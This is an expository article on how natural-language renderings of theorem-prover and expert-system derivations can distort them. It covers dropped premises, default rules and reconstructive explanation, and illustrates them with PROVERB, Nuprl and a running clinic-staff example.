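# Natural-language renderings of machine proofs and the distortions they introduce

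## What a machine proof is and what a faithful text of it would preserve

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that draw conclusions from stated premises by explicit rules. These programs include theorem provers, which search for proofs of mathematical or logical statements, and expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists to a particular case, such as a patient or a faulty engine. Many of them store a formal account of how each conclusion follows. Few people can read such an account, so since the 1970s researchers have written software that turns it into ordinary prose. MYCIN, a medical program of that decade, kept a trace of the rules it had applied and used it to answer the question HOW. Cyc, a very large hand-built collection of everyday facts and rules, presents its chains of reasoning in English.

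A text produced in this way is a *rendering*. It can mislead even when the proof is correct, because a dropped condition or an imprecise verb may lead the reader to believe something the program never derived. How much that matters depends on what people want the text for. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in expert systems, lists these purposes: assuring users that the reasoning is sound, persuading them to accept a surprising answer, training them, and helping designers find faulty inferences. Auditors and students therefore have a direct interest in the text matching the proof, as does anyone who knows the case and wants to check whether the program started from the right facts.

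### The recorded derivation

A *recorded derivation* is the formal structure of premises, rules, and linking steps that a program stores to show how a conclusion follows. TPTP, a project that maintains test problems and common file formats for theorem provers, defines a derivation as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows with no path leading back to its start, so no statement can help support itself. The leaves of the graph are formulas from the input, every other point is a formula inferred from one or more *parents*, and the root is the final result. At a minimum, the program must store the leaves and, for each inferred formula, references to its parents. TPTP's many further conditions for an acceptable proof include that each leaf must match a formula in the original problem and that the graph must contain only steps that lead to the result.

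The worked example in TPTP's documentation illustrates how far such a record is from an argument a person would offer. Its premises are that all humans are created equal, that some human got an A, that John is human, that John got an F, and that A and F are different grades. The statement to prove is that some human other than John is created equal to him. The prover first assumes there is no such human. It introduces the name sK0 for whoever got the A and infers that sK0 is created equal to John, so under the assumption sK0 must be John. John then has both an A and an F, which is impossible, so the assumption is false.

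The argument takes only a few sentences to tell, but the proof record contains 24 formulas, six from the input and eighteen inferred. The statement that the two grades differ appears four times under different labels because the prover records it again after each change of format. The step that negates the conjecture and the step that introduces the name sK0 each carry a special status label because neither result is a logical consequence of its parent formula. The formula stating that sK0 is human supports two later steps, so the proof is a graph rather than a tree.

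Programs other than theorem provers also need a record of their deductions. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, observed that problem-solving programs mix computation with deduction, leaving pieces of deduction scattered through the program's text and execution. He proposed collecting them in a separate component, the truth maintenance system, which stores each belief as a node and attaches *justifications* that name the other nodes the belief depends on. A node may have several justifications, so one conclusion can have several derivations, and a text must render a particular one. A recorded derivation may omit how the program searched for its answer, but it is the standard for judging renderings from here on.

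### A small example

Suppose that a program keeps the staff records of a clinic and reaches a conclusion about an employee named Dana. Its derivation has five starting points and two steps:

- F1 (fact): Dana works at the clinic.
- F2 (fact): The clinic is closed on 17 May.
- R1 (default rule): Staff of a closed clinic are off duty that day unless on call.
- A1 (assumption): Nothing recorded says Dana is on call.
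- R2 (rule): Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions.
- S1 (step, from F1, F2, R1 and A1): Dana is off duty on 17 May.
- S2 (step, from S1 and R2): Dana may not sign prescriptions on 17 May.

As a graph, with an arrow from each step to each of its inputs:

```
S2 ----> S1 ----> F1
 |        |-----> F2
 |        |-----> R1  (default)
 |        |-----> A1  (nothing recorded)
 |
 |-----> R2
```

The two steps look alike on the page, yet they are of very different kinds.

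S2 is a step of ordinary logic, and *natural deduction* shows what it consists of. This is a style of formal proof built from small rules that introduce or eliminate one logical word at a time. Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski published the first such systems, independently of each other, in 1934. Gentzen thought that earlier formal logic was remote from the way mathematicians argue, and he wanted a system that, in the words the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* quotes from him, "comes as close as possible to actual reasoning". In this style S2 takes three small inferences. The sign ∀ stands for "for every", → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not":

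```
1. ∀x ∀d (OffDuty(x, d) → ¬MaySign(x, d))                R2
2. ∀d (OffDuty(Dana, d) → ¬MaySign(Dana, d))             from 1, eliminate ∀
3. OffDuty(Dana, 17 May) → ¬MaySign(Dana, 17 May)        from 2, eliminate ∀
4. OffDuty(Dana, 17 May)                                 S1
5. ¬MaySign(Dana, 17 May)                                from 3 and 4, eliminate →
```

Most readers would rather apply R2 to Dana in a single step, as in the list above. A step that applies a whole definition or theorem at once is called an *assertion-level step*.

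Natural deduction also allows temporary suppositions. One may suppose that Dana is off duty on 18 May, infer that Dana may not sign prescriptions then, and close the supposition, keeping only the conditional that if Dana is off duty on 18 May, Dana may not sign that day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), most writers on the topic regard this device, the *subproof*, as what sets natural deduction apart from other methods. Jaśkowski drew a box around each subproof, and no formula inside a closed box could support a line outside it. Prose has no boxes, so the words "suppose" and "if" have to mark what is only supposed, and a reader who misses them will take it as fact that Dana is off duty on the 18th.

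S1 is less firm than S2 because it depends on R1, a *default rule*, which holds unless an exception is known. Antoniou (1998), in *A tutorial on default reasoning*, introduces the idea with a man who usually goes to work by bus. In the morning he says he will take the bus, but at the stop he reads that the drivers are on strike and takes this back. With a strict rule, he would have had to list every possible obstacle, including a strike, and rule each one out before leaving the house.

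In the notation of default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, a default has a prerequisite, something that it must be consistent to assume, and a consequent. R1 then looks like this:

```
WorksAt(x, c) ∧ Closed(c, d)  :  ¬OnCall(x, d)
----------------------------------------------
                 OffDuty(x, d)
```

Let E be everything the program currently holds, together with all that logically follows from it. The default applies when E contains the prerequisite and does not contain the negation of the assumption. For Dana, E contains F1 and F2, and it does not contain OnCall(Dana, 17 May). A1 is the second condition in words. It describes the contents of the record, so it would still be true if Dana were on call and a clerk had forgotten to enter it. Shortening A1 to "Dana is not on call" would therefore assert something the program has not established.

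Doyle's system can store this directly. A justification there has two lists, one of nodes that must be believed and one of nodes that must not be. For S1 the first list holds F1, F2 and R1, and the second holds the single node "Dana is on call on 17 May". If someone later enters that Dana is on call, the justification becomes invalid and the program withdraws S1, along with S2, which has no other support. In a purely mathematical proof, new axioms never undo an old result. Philosophers and logicians call retractable reasoning *defeasible*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes people who reason this way as reserving the right to retract a conclusion when they learn more.

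### Four stages between the derivation and the text

Turning a proof graph into a paragraph involves four kinds of decision. The software or person first *rebuilds* the derivation in steps of a size that readers recognise, then *omits* what readers do not need, *orders* what remains into a linear sequence, and *words* each statement and link. *PROVERB*, a system that explains machine-found natural deduction proofs, roughly follows these stages. One algorithm abstracts the proof into larger steps, and a presentation module then plans the text and puts it into English. Other systems combine several of the stages.

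Felty and Hager (1988), in *Explaining Modal Logic Proofs*, describe a theorem prover that stores each proof as a nested expression and has one text-writing function for every inference rule. The function for an argument by cases, for instance, places the finished texts of the two cases between fixed phrases that introduce each case and state the common conclusion. Even for a proof of a few lines, they noted that they had "made choices in the presentation". Their output stated which object replaced which variable, and they remarked that an experienced logician would probably omit those sentences. Changing one function would remove them.

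They then wrote two texts for a version of a well-known puzzle in which a queen's two advisors reason about the spots on their foreheads. One text only lists the assumptions and the two cases. The other explains what each advisor knows in terms of the situations that are possible given her knowledge. Both texts are based on the same formal proof, so a derivation does not by itself determine how its text should read.

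Dana's case is small but still needs all four stages. Rebuilding combines the three inferences inside S2 into one. Omission might remove F1 from a text for Dana's own manager, who hardly needs to be told where Dana works. The order can vary, since the text can open with either the facts or the conclusion about signing. The wording has to make clear that "may not sign" is a prohibition, since in English it can also mean that Dana might choose not to.

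### What a faithful text keeps

A *faithful rendering* states the same conclusion, with the same strength, from the same premises, by links the derivation contains. For Dana one such text would be:

> Dana works at the clinic, which is closed on 17 May. Staff of a closed clinic are off duty that day unless they are on call, and there is no record that Dana is on call. So, as far as the record shows, Dana is off duty on 17 May. Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions, so, again as far as the record shows, Dana must not sign any that day.

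The conclusion is the easiest of the four to check. The text "Dana may not sign prescriptions" changes it by leaving out the date, which turns a one-day ban into a standing one.

Strength is harder to preserve because each statement inherits it from the statements it depends on. S2 depends on S1, which depends on A1, so the last sentence needs the reservation as much as the one before it. That is why the text above repeats it in the phrase "on the same footing". A writer might otherwise state S2 flatly, because R2 has no exceptions and the step from S1 to S2 is as rigorous as any in mathematics.

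A text can misstate the premises by dropping one or adding one. "The clinic is closed, so Dana must not sign" leaves out R2 and everything about being on call. "Dana is not on call" replaces A1 with a claim about Dana that the program had no evidence for.

A text can state the right conclusion but get the links wrong. The sentence "Dana must not sign on 17 May, because a closed clinic issues no prescriptions" gives a plausible reason that appears nowhere in the derivation. A reader who accepted it would expect the ban to apply to every employee of the clinic, including a colleague on call that day, which the derivation does not support.

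The requirement about links also limits what a text may explain. Southwick reports an example that William Clancey drew from MYCIN, which had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. The drug discolours young children's teeth, but the rule did not include that reason. When Clancey tried to teach with MYCIN's rules, he found that the trace of a consultation did not explain why a conclusion follows from a premise. A rendering that mentioned the teeth would be true and more useful to a student, but it would go beyond the derivation. An auditor who took it for a report of what the program had done would wrongly think the program contained that reason. The same applies to R2, because the clinic's record gives no reason why off-duty staff may not sign.

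A *distortion* is any difference between what a competent reader takes from the text and what the derivation contains. Because this depends on the reader, checking each sentence against its formula will not catch every distortion. Omissions can also mislead. Southwick summarises research on conversation according to which a listener who expects to be told something if it is known will conclude, on not hearing it, that it is false. A text that never mentions being on call may therefore lead a reader to suppose that the question has been considered and settled. Other omissions are harmless by the same test. For example, Dana's manager loses nothing if F1 is missing.

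Faithfulness is separate from readability. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, list *fidelity* and *naturalness* separately among nine items. Fidelity means that the explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning; naturalness means that it is coherent and follows the patterns of human discourse. A line-by-line translation of the 24 formulas about John would have high fidelity but almost no naturalness. Moore and Paris also hold that fidelity requires the software to build its text from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems, because sentences a programmer wrote in advance go out of date as the system changes. That is a good reason to distrust prewritten sentences, but text built from the live knowledge can still be unfaithful. For example, a generator with a faulty rule for "unless" would drop the exception from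 R1 every time it ran.

Persuasiveness is separate from faithfulness and can conflict with it. Moore and Paris give the example of a program that advises programmers on style and tries to persuade the user to replace one command, SETQ, with another, SETF. The knowledge base holds many differences between the two, and the text planner picks the one that bears on a goal the user shares, which is making the code easier to maintain. The resulting text doesn't contradict the knowledge base, and the selection is reasonable for advice. It would be more troubling for a proof, because the most persuasive point may not be the one the inference depends on. Southwick warned that some explanations may "cause a user to feel happy with a system's conclusion" while withholding what the user would need to refute it. He proposed judging an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on the conclusion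 or refute it.

By that measure the faithful text about Dana does well, though it is less convincing than a flat "Dana is off duty". It shows readers the facts and A1, the weakest point in the derivation. If the clinic really closes on 27 May and a clerk mistyped F2, both steps are still correct inferences from the stored facts, so no check of the logic will find the mistake. A colleague who reads the date in the text can notice that it is wrong.

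## Rebuilding the proof in steps a reader recognises

Dana's derivation is easy to follow because a person might take each of its two steps. Automated theorem provers seldom store proofs of that kind. Many first break every premise into *clauses*, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or", and then look for a contradiction, as in the proof about John. They search by repeating a single step, called *resolution*. The prover finds one clause containing a statement and another containing its negation, cancels those two, and combines whatever remains into a new clause.

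A fact from elementary set theory shows what comes out. A set U is a subset of a set F, written U ⊂ F, if every member of U is also a member of F. So if U ⊂ F and the object x is in U (written x ∈ U), then x is in F. The signs ⊄ and ∉ deny these statements. A resolution prover might store the following *refutation*, in which s, t and z can stand for anything:

```
1. s ⊄ t  or  z ∉ s  or  z ∈ t     one part of the definition of subset
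2. U ⊂ F                           premise
3. x ∈ U                           premise
4. x ∉ F                           the opposite of the goal
5. s ⊄ F  or  x ∉ s                from 1 and 4
6. x ∉ U                           from 2 and 5
7. contradiction                   from 3 and 6
```

A text could follow this line by line: suppose x is not in F; then x is in no subset of F; U is such a subset, so x is not in U; but x is in U. This reads well because the argument is short. A longer refutation is harder to follow, because it contains many statements like lines 5 and 6, which follow only from the supposition and are in fact false. The reader has to keep them all in mind and can rely on none of them afterwards. Line 1 has another defect. The definition of subset is split into three clauses, and the two that the proof does not need contain a name the prover has invented for "some member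 of s that is not in t". The familiar definition no longer appears anywhere.

The direct proof in natural deduction keeps the definition whole:

```
1. ∀S ∀T (S ⊂ T ↔ ∀z (z ∈ S → z ∈ T))    definition of subset
2. U ⊂ F ↔ ∀z (z ∈ U → z ∈ F)            from 1, with U for S and F for T
3. U ⊂ F → ∀z (z ∈ U → z ∈ F)            from 2, one direction of ↔
4. ∀z (z ∈ U → z ∈ F)                    from 3 and the premise U ⊂ F
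5. x ∈ U → x ∈ F                         from 4, with x for z
6. x ∈ F                                 from 5 and the premise x ∈ U
```

Every line is now true if the premises are, but the proof takes five inferences and most readers want only one. It takes six if replacing S and replacing T are counted separately, as the two replacements in Dana's S2 were.

Such small steps read oddly when written out. In *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output*, Ganesalingam and Gowers (2016) give the example that 3 to the power 996 leaves remainder 1 on division by 997. This follows at once from Fermat's little theorem, which covers any prime and any number that is not a multiple of it. A step-by-step text, however, includes a sentence saying that *if* 997 is prime and 3 is not a multiple of 997, then the result holds, and only afterwards adds that both conditions are true. No mathematician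 would write that conditional sentence. Deleting all such sentences doesn't solve the problem, because other steps may come between the special case of the theorem and its use, and the text would then depend on a fact last mentioned some time before.

They compare the problem to decompilation, the attempt to recover readable source code from machine code. Translating a human proof into logical steps preserves the logic but destroys structure that matters to people, and reversing the process is extremely difficult.

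### One step for each definition

Xiaorong Huang's PROVERB tries to recover that structure from a natural deduction proof, such as one that other software has converted from a prover's output. In *Proof Verbalization as an Application of NLG*, Huang and Fiedler (1997) describe how a macroplanner puts the proof into a linear order, a microplanner then plans the sentences, and a realizer makes them grammatical. The quality of the text depends heavily on a preprocessor that shortens the proof before these components run.

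Huang (1993), in *The Presentation of Proofs at the Assertion Level*, started from the way mathematics textbooks justify their steps. A few steps only name a rule of logic. Occasionally an author notes that a whole subproof resembles one the reader already knows. Between these extremes, an author applies a definition, an axiom, a theorem or an earlier intermediate result, as in "x is in F by the definition of subset". Huang calls any formula that an author can apply this way an *assertion*. People can break an assertion-level step into small logical inferences if asked, but they almost never do so when presenting a proof.

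The rule for the subset example comes straight from the direct proof. Its starting points, apart from the definition, were U ⊂ F and x ∈ U, and it ended with x ∈ F. If one removes the four lines in between and lets the letters stand for any object and any sets, what remains is a rule of inference. The same definition supplies several more:

| From | Infer | How the rule arises |
|---|---|---|
| x ∈ U and U ⊂ F | x ∈ F | the whole direct proof |
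| x ∉ F and U ⊂ F | x ∉ U | contraposition of the first rule |
| x ∈ U and x ∉ F | U ⊄ F | contraposition of the first rule |
| U ⊂ F | every member of U is in F | stopping the direct proof at line 4 |

Contraposition relies on the fact that if premises yield a false conclusion, at least one of the premises is false. Huang proves that each assertion produces only finitely many rules and stores them compactly as trees, usually one or two trees per assertion. Applying the subset fact therefore takes one inference instead of five, which shortens a written proof by four lines.

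The method also applies outside mathematics. One of Huang's examples is an axiom about which animals eat which, taken from a well-known test puzzle. In Dana's case, the method turns R2 into the rule "from 'off duty', infer 'may not sign'" and, by contraposition, "from 'may sign', infer 'not off duty'". Huang's scheme assumes ordinary logic, but R1 is a default rule and works in one direction only. It supports the inference from a closed clinic to staff being off duty, but not from a member of staff being at work to the clinic being open. A rebuilding program that contraposed R1 would be using a rule that the clinic's system does not have.

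Applying these rules to an existing proof raises a practical problem. One could ask, at every line, whether any formula known at that point would justify the line in a single step. That amounts to proving the theorem again, and the search can explode. One could instead look only for groups of lines with exactly the shape of the direct proof above, but machine-made proofs are often so twisted that few groups have it. Huang's algorithm is a compromise. It goes through the proof from the beginning and treats each line as follows:

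1. It takes as candidates only the definitions and theorems on which the line already depends.
2. It follows the recorded references back from the line and collects the earlier lines it can reach.
3. If some candidate, applied to some of those earlier lines, gives the present line in one step, it replaces the old justification with the new one. Where several candidates work, it picks the one that removes the most lines.

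It works forwards, so later lines benefit from the shortening of earlier ones. At the end it deletes every line that the conclusion no longer needs.

Huang's main example is the theorem that a group and any smaller group inside it share the same unit. A group is a set with an operation such as addition, and its *unit* is the element that changes nothing, as 0 does in addition. The algorithm cut the machine-made proof from 134 lines to 15, of which eleven apply an assertion. The other four introduce or close a temporary supposition or do similar structural work. One of the fifteen is the subset step, which shows that a member of the smaller group belongs to the larger. Expanding the assertion-level steps into their natural small ones gives a proof of only 43 lines, so most of the original 134 were detours. Proofs that were tidy to begin with shrink by about two thirds.

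The method comes close to faithfulness, but it can still change the set of premises. The lines that a new step replaces are not always a longer version of that step; Huang notes that they are usually equivalent in logic but more complex in structure. Suppose a prover showed that x is in F by using a stored theorem about unions. Since U ⊂ F, the union of U and F is F, and x, being in U, is in that union. If the prover had also used the definition of subset along the way, the algorithm could justify the last line by that definition and delete the rest, including the theorem about unions. A mathematician would welcome the omission, but someone who suspected an error in that theorem and used the text to find which results depended on it would get a wrong answer.

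A rebuilt proof may lose a premise but never gains one, because the algorithm considers only assertions and lines that the original proof already used. Huang chose this restriction to keep the search small, and preventing added premises is a side benefit.

The algorithm still handles refutations poorly. When a proof is mainly indirect, most of its lines derive only a contradiction, and definitions can justify few of them. The algorithm shortens such a proof by about a third, but Huang judged the result too tedious to read.

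Huang (1999), in *Translating Machine-Generated Resolution Proofs into ND-Proofs at the Assertion Level*, deals with the earlier conversion from resolution to natural deduction. The usual procedure broke premises and conclusion into their smallest parts and then derived the theorem through several nested levels of proof by contradiction, with heuristics to improve the result. Huang showed that this detour is unnecessary in the common situation where a resolution move cancels part of a definition or theorem against a clause consisting of a single statement. Such a move corresponds to a piece of direct proof that mathematicians recognise as applying that definition or theorem. In the refutation above, cancelling line 1 against the premises in lines 2 and 3 gives x ∈ F directly in two moves, without using the supposition in line 4. The correspondence helps less with moves that combine two clauses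 of several alternatives each, and provers make many of those.

### Large steps from the start

PROVERB repairs a proof after the fact. Several researchers arranged matters so that less repair was necessary.

Felty and Hager, whose theorem prover has a text-writing function for each inference rule, changed the rules to explain proofs in the logic of knowledge. A standard method translates "the agent knows P" into ordinary logic as "P holds in every situation related to the present one", and then uses an ordinary prover. Under this translation, the principle that whatever an agent knows is true becomes a statement about a relation R that links every situation to itself. The resulting text is correct, but it mentions only R, a letter a and a property P, and never uses the word "know". Felty and Hager hold that an explanation should use concepts with meaning in its own field, so they gave the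 prover inference rules for knowledge itself. The proof and its text then share one vocabulary, and the proof doesn't need rebuilding. The drawback is that someone has to write suitable rules for every new field.

If the steps are not rebuilt, the text stays close to logic. Ganesalingam and Gowers reproduce an example from an earlier system by Felty and Dale Miller, which converts a proof tree into more readable form. The example is a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Each sentence is clear enough, but the sentences consist largely of formulas, and they include reasons such as "by modus ponens", which a mathematician would leave out.

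*Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable, 1999) starts from proofs that people have already built in large steps. In the proof system Nuprl, a user proves a theorem by calling *tactics*, small programs that each carry out many primitive inferences. The sample theorem states that, when subtraction stops at zero, taking away b and then c gives the same result as taking away b + c. Its Nuprl proof has eight tactic steps, made up of 674 primitive ones. Holland-Minkley and her colleagues criticise PROVERB's rebuilding as slow and dependent on heuristics, and argue that a tactic proof already resembles the result PROVERB works towards.

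To test this, they asked nine people, from Nuprl experts to complete newcomers, to translate formal proofs into English, and collected 52 translations of fourteen proofs about whole numbers. Of the 280 matches between proof steps and sentences, 64 per cent were one-to-one, and 91 per cent were either one-to-one or one-to-two. About half of the exceptions to the one-to-one pattern came from arguments by cases or by analogy. These figures support the claim less firmly than they seem to, because the participants were translating existing Nuprl proofs, and translators tend to go sentence by sentence. The proofs also came from a library whose creators had aimed at readability. People asked to prove the same theorems on their own might have chosen quite different steps.

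A tactic proof also lacks some information that a text needs, because some tactics search for an argument and leave no record suited to an explanation. Nuprl only has to establish that an inference is correct, but a reader wants to know why. While planning the text, the generator can therefore query Nuprl and inspect the primitive proof below the tactics.

The sample output nevertheless contains a distortion. Towards the end, the proof splits into two cases, one of which assumes that 0 is less than −c. That case is impossible because c is a natural number. The Nuprl proof handles it by asserting that c = 0 and substituting. The generated paragraph omits c = 0 and only rewrites some formulas before stating that the theorem is proved, so a reader who trusts it will think the case can occur.

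Other systems construct a proof only when someone asks for an explanation. Chalupsky and Russ (2002), in *WhyNot*, distinguish three ways in which a system that answers questions from stored facts and rules can obtain a proof to explain. It can record the proof while answering, answer the question again in an "explanation mode", or generate a proof independently of how it found the answer. As an example of proofs generated solely for explanation, they cite Deborah McGuinness's 1996 work on description logics, a family of formal languages for defining categories and the relations between them. Programs for these logics often use specialised procedures, built for speed, that leave no readable argument.

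A recorded proof is evidence of what the program did, and a rerun is nearly as good if the facts haven't changed since. An independently generated proof shares only its conclusion with the original computation. It can show that the answer is right, and failure to find any proof is a useful warning that the fast procedure may have made a mistake. But if the procedure reached a correct answer for a bad reason, the explanation will still look sound.

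### A prover that works in human steps

Ganesalingam and Gowers wrote a prover restricted to moves that a mathematician would make, rather than converting finished machine proofs. It solves elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, which are sets with a distance defined between any two points. At each step the program has a list of assumptions and a list of statements still to show, and it makes the first applicable move in a fixed ranking. Safe moves such as tidying a formula come first. Expanding a definition ranks low, because it rules out arguments that use the defined notion as a whole. Using a placeholder for an object not yet found comes last. The program never undoes a move, and it stops when it is stuck. Each kind of move has its own sentence pattern, and the text consists mainly of those sentences in the order of the moves, with some smoothing afterwards.

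The restriction has drawbacks. The program solves nothing that existing automatic provers cannot, and its users have to supply background results suited to each problem, since otherwise it may prove a simple fact from an advanced one. Unlike some provers, it also does not check its proofs with a small trusted core. However, the text closely follows the program's actual steps, because the design excludes any step that cannot be expressed in a natural sentence.

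They tested the results on Gowers's blog in 2013. An undergraduate and a PhD student, neither of whom knew the purpose, each wrote proofs for five problems, which made fifteen texts with the program's proofs. Readers could comment freely and award points for clarity and style, but could not see each other's comments until the experiment ended. No one said they suspected that a program had written some of the texts. However, many readers criticised the program's proofs, and for most of the problems they preferred the human ones.

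A second post revealed that the program had written one of the three proofs for each problem and invited people to vote on which. Every problem drew at least 300 votes, and the first drew more than 1,000. Typically about half the voters chose correctly, and slightly fewer than half of those were certain. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so voters who knew what to look for had some success. They also had a clue, since all the program's proofs ended with the words "we are done". The results therefore support Ganesalingam and Gowers's modest claim that a program's authorship is not obvious. How many voters were used to reading proofs was not recorded.

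One complaint from the readers bears on faithfulness. Many of the problems require a proof to produce a small distance with a certain property, and the readers disliked that the program wrote out in detail how it had found a suitable value. Mathematicians normally announce the value at the start and then show that it works. Ganesalingam and Gowers planned to offer two texts in future, an ordinary proof that does this and a separate account of how the program discovered the value. The logical support for the conclusion is the same in both. The ordinary proof leaves out only the history of the search, which a recorded derivation may also leave out.

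### Must the text follow the program's own line?

In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Michael Wick and William Thompson went much further than leaving out the search. They argued that expert systems' explanations were little more than a trace of their problem-solving steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained the systems far better than the people who used them. An effective explanation, they held, often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and bring in further knowledge of the subject, so producing one is a problem in its own right. Wick and Thompson set out the approach at length in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), and Kühn and Birk applied it to manufacturing in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (1993).

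Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, separates the *line of reasoning*, which the system followed, from the *line of explanation*, which a second process builds by finding plausible connections between elements of the first. He bases this mainly on human experts, who often cannot remember how they solved a problem and, when asked, build an account from partial memories and textbook knowledge. Wick suggests that this freedom to reconstruct may be part of why human explanations are so good. He concludes that if a system's strategy is too complicated for its users, the explanation may substitute a more understandable one.

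The comparison with experts can also count against the person making it. An expert who reconstructs an account in good faith may give an excellent justification that had nothing to do with the original decision. That may satisfy patients who want to know whether a treatment is right for them, but it won't satisfy an investigator who wants to know why the expert made a mistake last year.

Moore and Paris, by contrast, demand fidelity, and Holland-Minkley and her colleagues likewise ask that a text be faithful to the essential reasoning behind a proof. Wick grants that a trace helps developers debug, analyse and maintain a system. Auditors ask many "what if" and "why not" questions, and Wick adds that, with traditional techniques, the method a system used to solve a problem is mainly useful for answering questions of this kind.

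Part of the disagreement disappears once we know what the reader asked for. Wick distinguishes *world explanations*, which explain things and events, such as how the heart works, from *decision explanations*, which explain the steps behind a solution. "Why may Dana not sign on 17 May?" can be a request for either. A pharmacist holding a prescription wants to know what in the clinic's rules and records forbids it, and any sound argument is enough. An auditor wants to know how the program concluded that it was forbidden. The two sides conflict only when a text written for the pharmacist reaches the auditor.

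Suppose that the clinic's records also contain a fact F3, that Dana is on leave on 17 May, and a strict rule R3, that staff on leave are off duty. The program never used either of them. Its derivation is still the one with the closed clinic and the missing on-call entry. A process that looks for the clearest argument could then produce this:

> Dana is on leave on 17 May, and staff on leave are off duty. Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions, so Dana must not sign any that day.

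This version is better for the pharmacist, and a proof checker would accept every step. Both new premises are in the records, and the conclusion is the same. The argument is stronger than the program's because it has no exception for staff on call and doesn't need the qualifier "as far as the record shows".

It would mislead the auditor in several ways. The closure date does not appear, so the auditor cannot notice a typing error in it. If Dana cancels the leave, the auditor will expect the ban to end, but the program keeps it because the stored justification for S1 does not mention leave. If somebody enters that Dana is on call, the program withdraws the ban, which the text gives the auditor no reason to expect. Checking the logic cannot reveal the problem, since a checker establishes only that a conclusion follows from the premises it receives, not that the program used those premises.

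The rule that a text must follow the program also works badly if taken literally. It would require the text about groups to report all 134 lines, detours included, and the text about subsets to begin by assuming something false. Few auditors would want either. An auditor needs the text to name exactly the premises the program relied on, and each of its steps to condense a path that exists in the derivation. The text about Dana's leave fails to meet these requirements in its first sentence. *PROVERB* also describes itself as reconstructive, but the PROVERB system never adds premises when it condenses a proof.

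A program can also present invented reasoning without deceiving anybody, if it marks what it invented. Chalupsky and Russ's tool WhyNot handles questions that a system could not answer and for which no proof exists. It builds the most plausible partial proofs it can and scores them. In their example, the system does not know whether Fred speaks German. One partial proof, with a score of 0.708, assumes that Fred's parent Phil was born in Germany. Another, with a score of 0.556, assumes that Fred is a German citizen. The tool prints an exclamation mark beside each fact in the system's store and a question mark beside each fact it has assumed. Anyone who turned the first proof into prose and left out the question mark would be telling readers that Phil was born in Germany.

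## Leaving steps and premises out

Leaving out WhyNot's question mark would mislead readers, but many other omissions do no harm. Software that shortens a proof has to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones, and Dana's derivation contains an example of each. The following text leaves out S1, the step that Dana is off duty:

> Dana works at the clinic, which is closed on 17 May. Staff of a closed clinic are off duty unless on call, and there is no record that Dana is on call. Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions, so, as far as the record shows, Dana must not sign any that day.

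The next text keeps S1 but leaves out A1, the assumption that nothing recorded says Dana is on call. The phrase "as far as the record shows" has to go too, because it would hint at A1:

> Dana works at the clinic, which is closed on 17 May. Staff of a closed clinic are off duty that day unless they are on call. So Dana is off duty on 17 May. Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions, so Dana must not sign any that day.

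A reader can easily supply S1, because it follows from the sentences around the gap. If A1 is left out, nothing in the remaining text implies it. The reader may suppose that somebody confirmed that Dana is not on call, that the program looked for an entry and found none, or that the program ignored the exception. If Dana is on call, the conclusion is false.

S1 is a step in the derivation, so readers can recover it from a text that contains the statements supporting it. A1 is a leaf, so nothing else in the derivation supports it. Readers can recover a leaf only if they already know it, as Dana's manager knows where Dana works. The program established A1 by searching the whole record for an on-call entry and finding none. Readers cannot do the same, because the text contains only a selection from that record.

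These examples suggest that an omission is harmless when a reader with the expected background can rebuild the missing step or premise from the text.

"Can rebuild" has to refer to what an actual reader can do. If it meant only that the item follows logically, every intermediate step could be left out. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) points out that one may merge neighbouring steps of a proof as long as each resulting step is sound, and that the limit of this process is a single step from the premises to the conclusion. Such a text would still be readable in Dana's case, but for a theorem about groups it would consist of the axioms followed by the theorem, which would help almost nobody. The reader must also rebuild the item that is missing. Someone who fills the gap left by A1 by assuming that Dana must be on leave has a coherent argument, but it is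 not the program's.

### Dropping what the reader has just read

The cautious way to shorten a text is to avoid repeating reasons. Huang, in *Planning Reference Choices for Argumentative Texts* (1994), studied how textbook authors refer to reasons they have already established and found that they state a reason, drop it or hint at it. In his examples, a group F contains a smaller group U with the same unit, e. For any member u of U, u * e = u because e is the unit of U and u belongs to U. An author may write that, since u is an element of U, u * e = u by the definition of unit. The author then states that u belongs to U but only hints, with the words "definition of unit", that e is the unit.

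PROVERB chooses among these forms by estimating whether the reason is still in the reader's mind. It keeps track of the nested subproofs that make up the text. A reason counts as near if it belongs to the current subproof or to the one immediately around it, or if it is the conclusion of a finished subproof directly inside the current one. PROVERB also counts how many statements it has made since it last mentioned the reason explicitly. The two measures together settle the form:

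| Where the reason stands | Mentioned recently | Mentioned some time ago |
|---|---|---|
| Near | drop it | hint if possible, otherwise state it |
| Elsewhere in the proof | hint if possible, otherwise drop it | state it |

The program treats the theorem's premises as remote on both measures unless the proof opens by repeating them, so it does not leave out a premise that the proof has never mentioned.

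PROVERB has separate rules for naming the definition, theorem or logical rule that justifies a step. It replaces most logical rules with words such as "thus", on the assumption that readers know elementary logic. It announces rules that shape the argument, such as a division into cases, because they help readers follow the proof. It leaves out definitions from the theories that the current one builds on, so a text about groups does not cite the definition of subset. It must at least hint at definitions from group theory itself.

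These choices affect each other. To show that e is in U, PROVERB uses the fact that e is the unit of U, but leaves this fact out of the text because it mentioned it only two steps earlier. Without that premise to suggest the definition of unit element, PROVERB has to name the definition, so the sentence gives the definition as the reason that e is in U.

Near the end of the proof, PROVERB writes that, since F is a group, e and 1 (the unit of F) are equal by the uniqueness of solution. This step works because e and 1 both solve the equation u * X = u, but the sentence mentions neither fact. Both appear in the four sentences before it, so a reader who has followed the proof can supply them. Quoted alone, the sentence gives the impression that the result needs only that F is a group.

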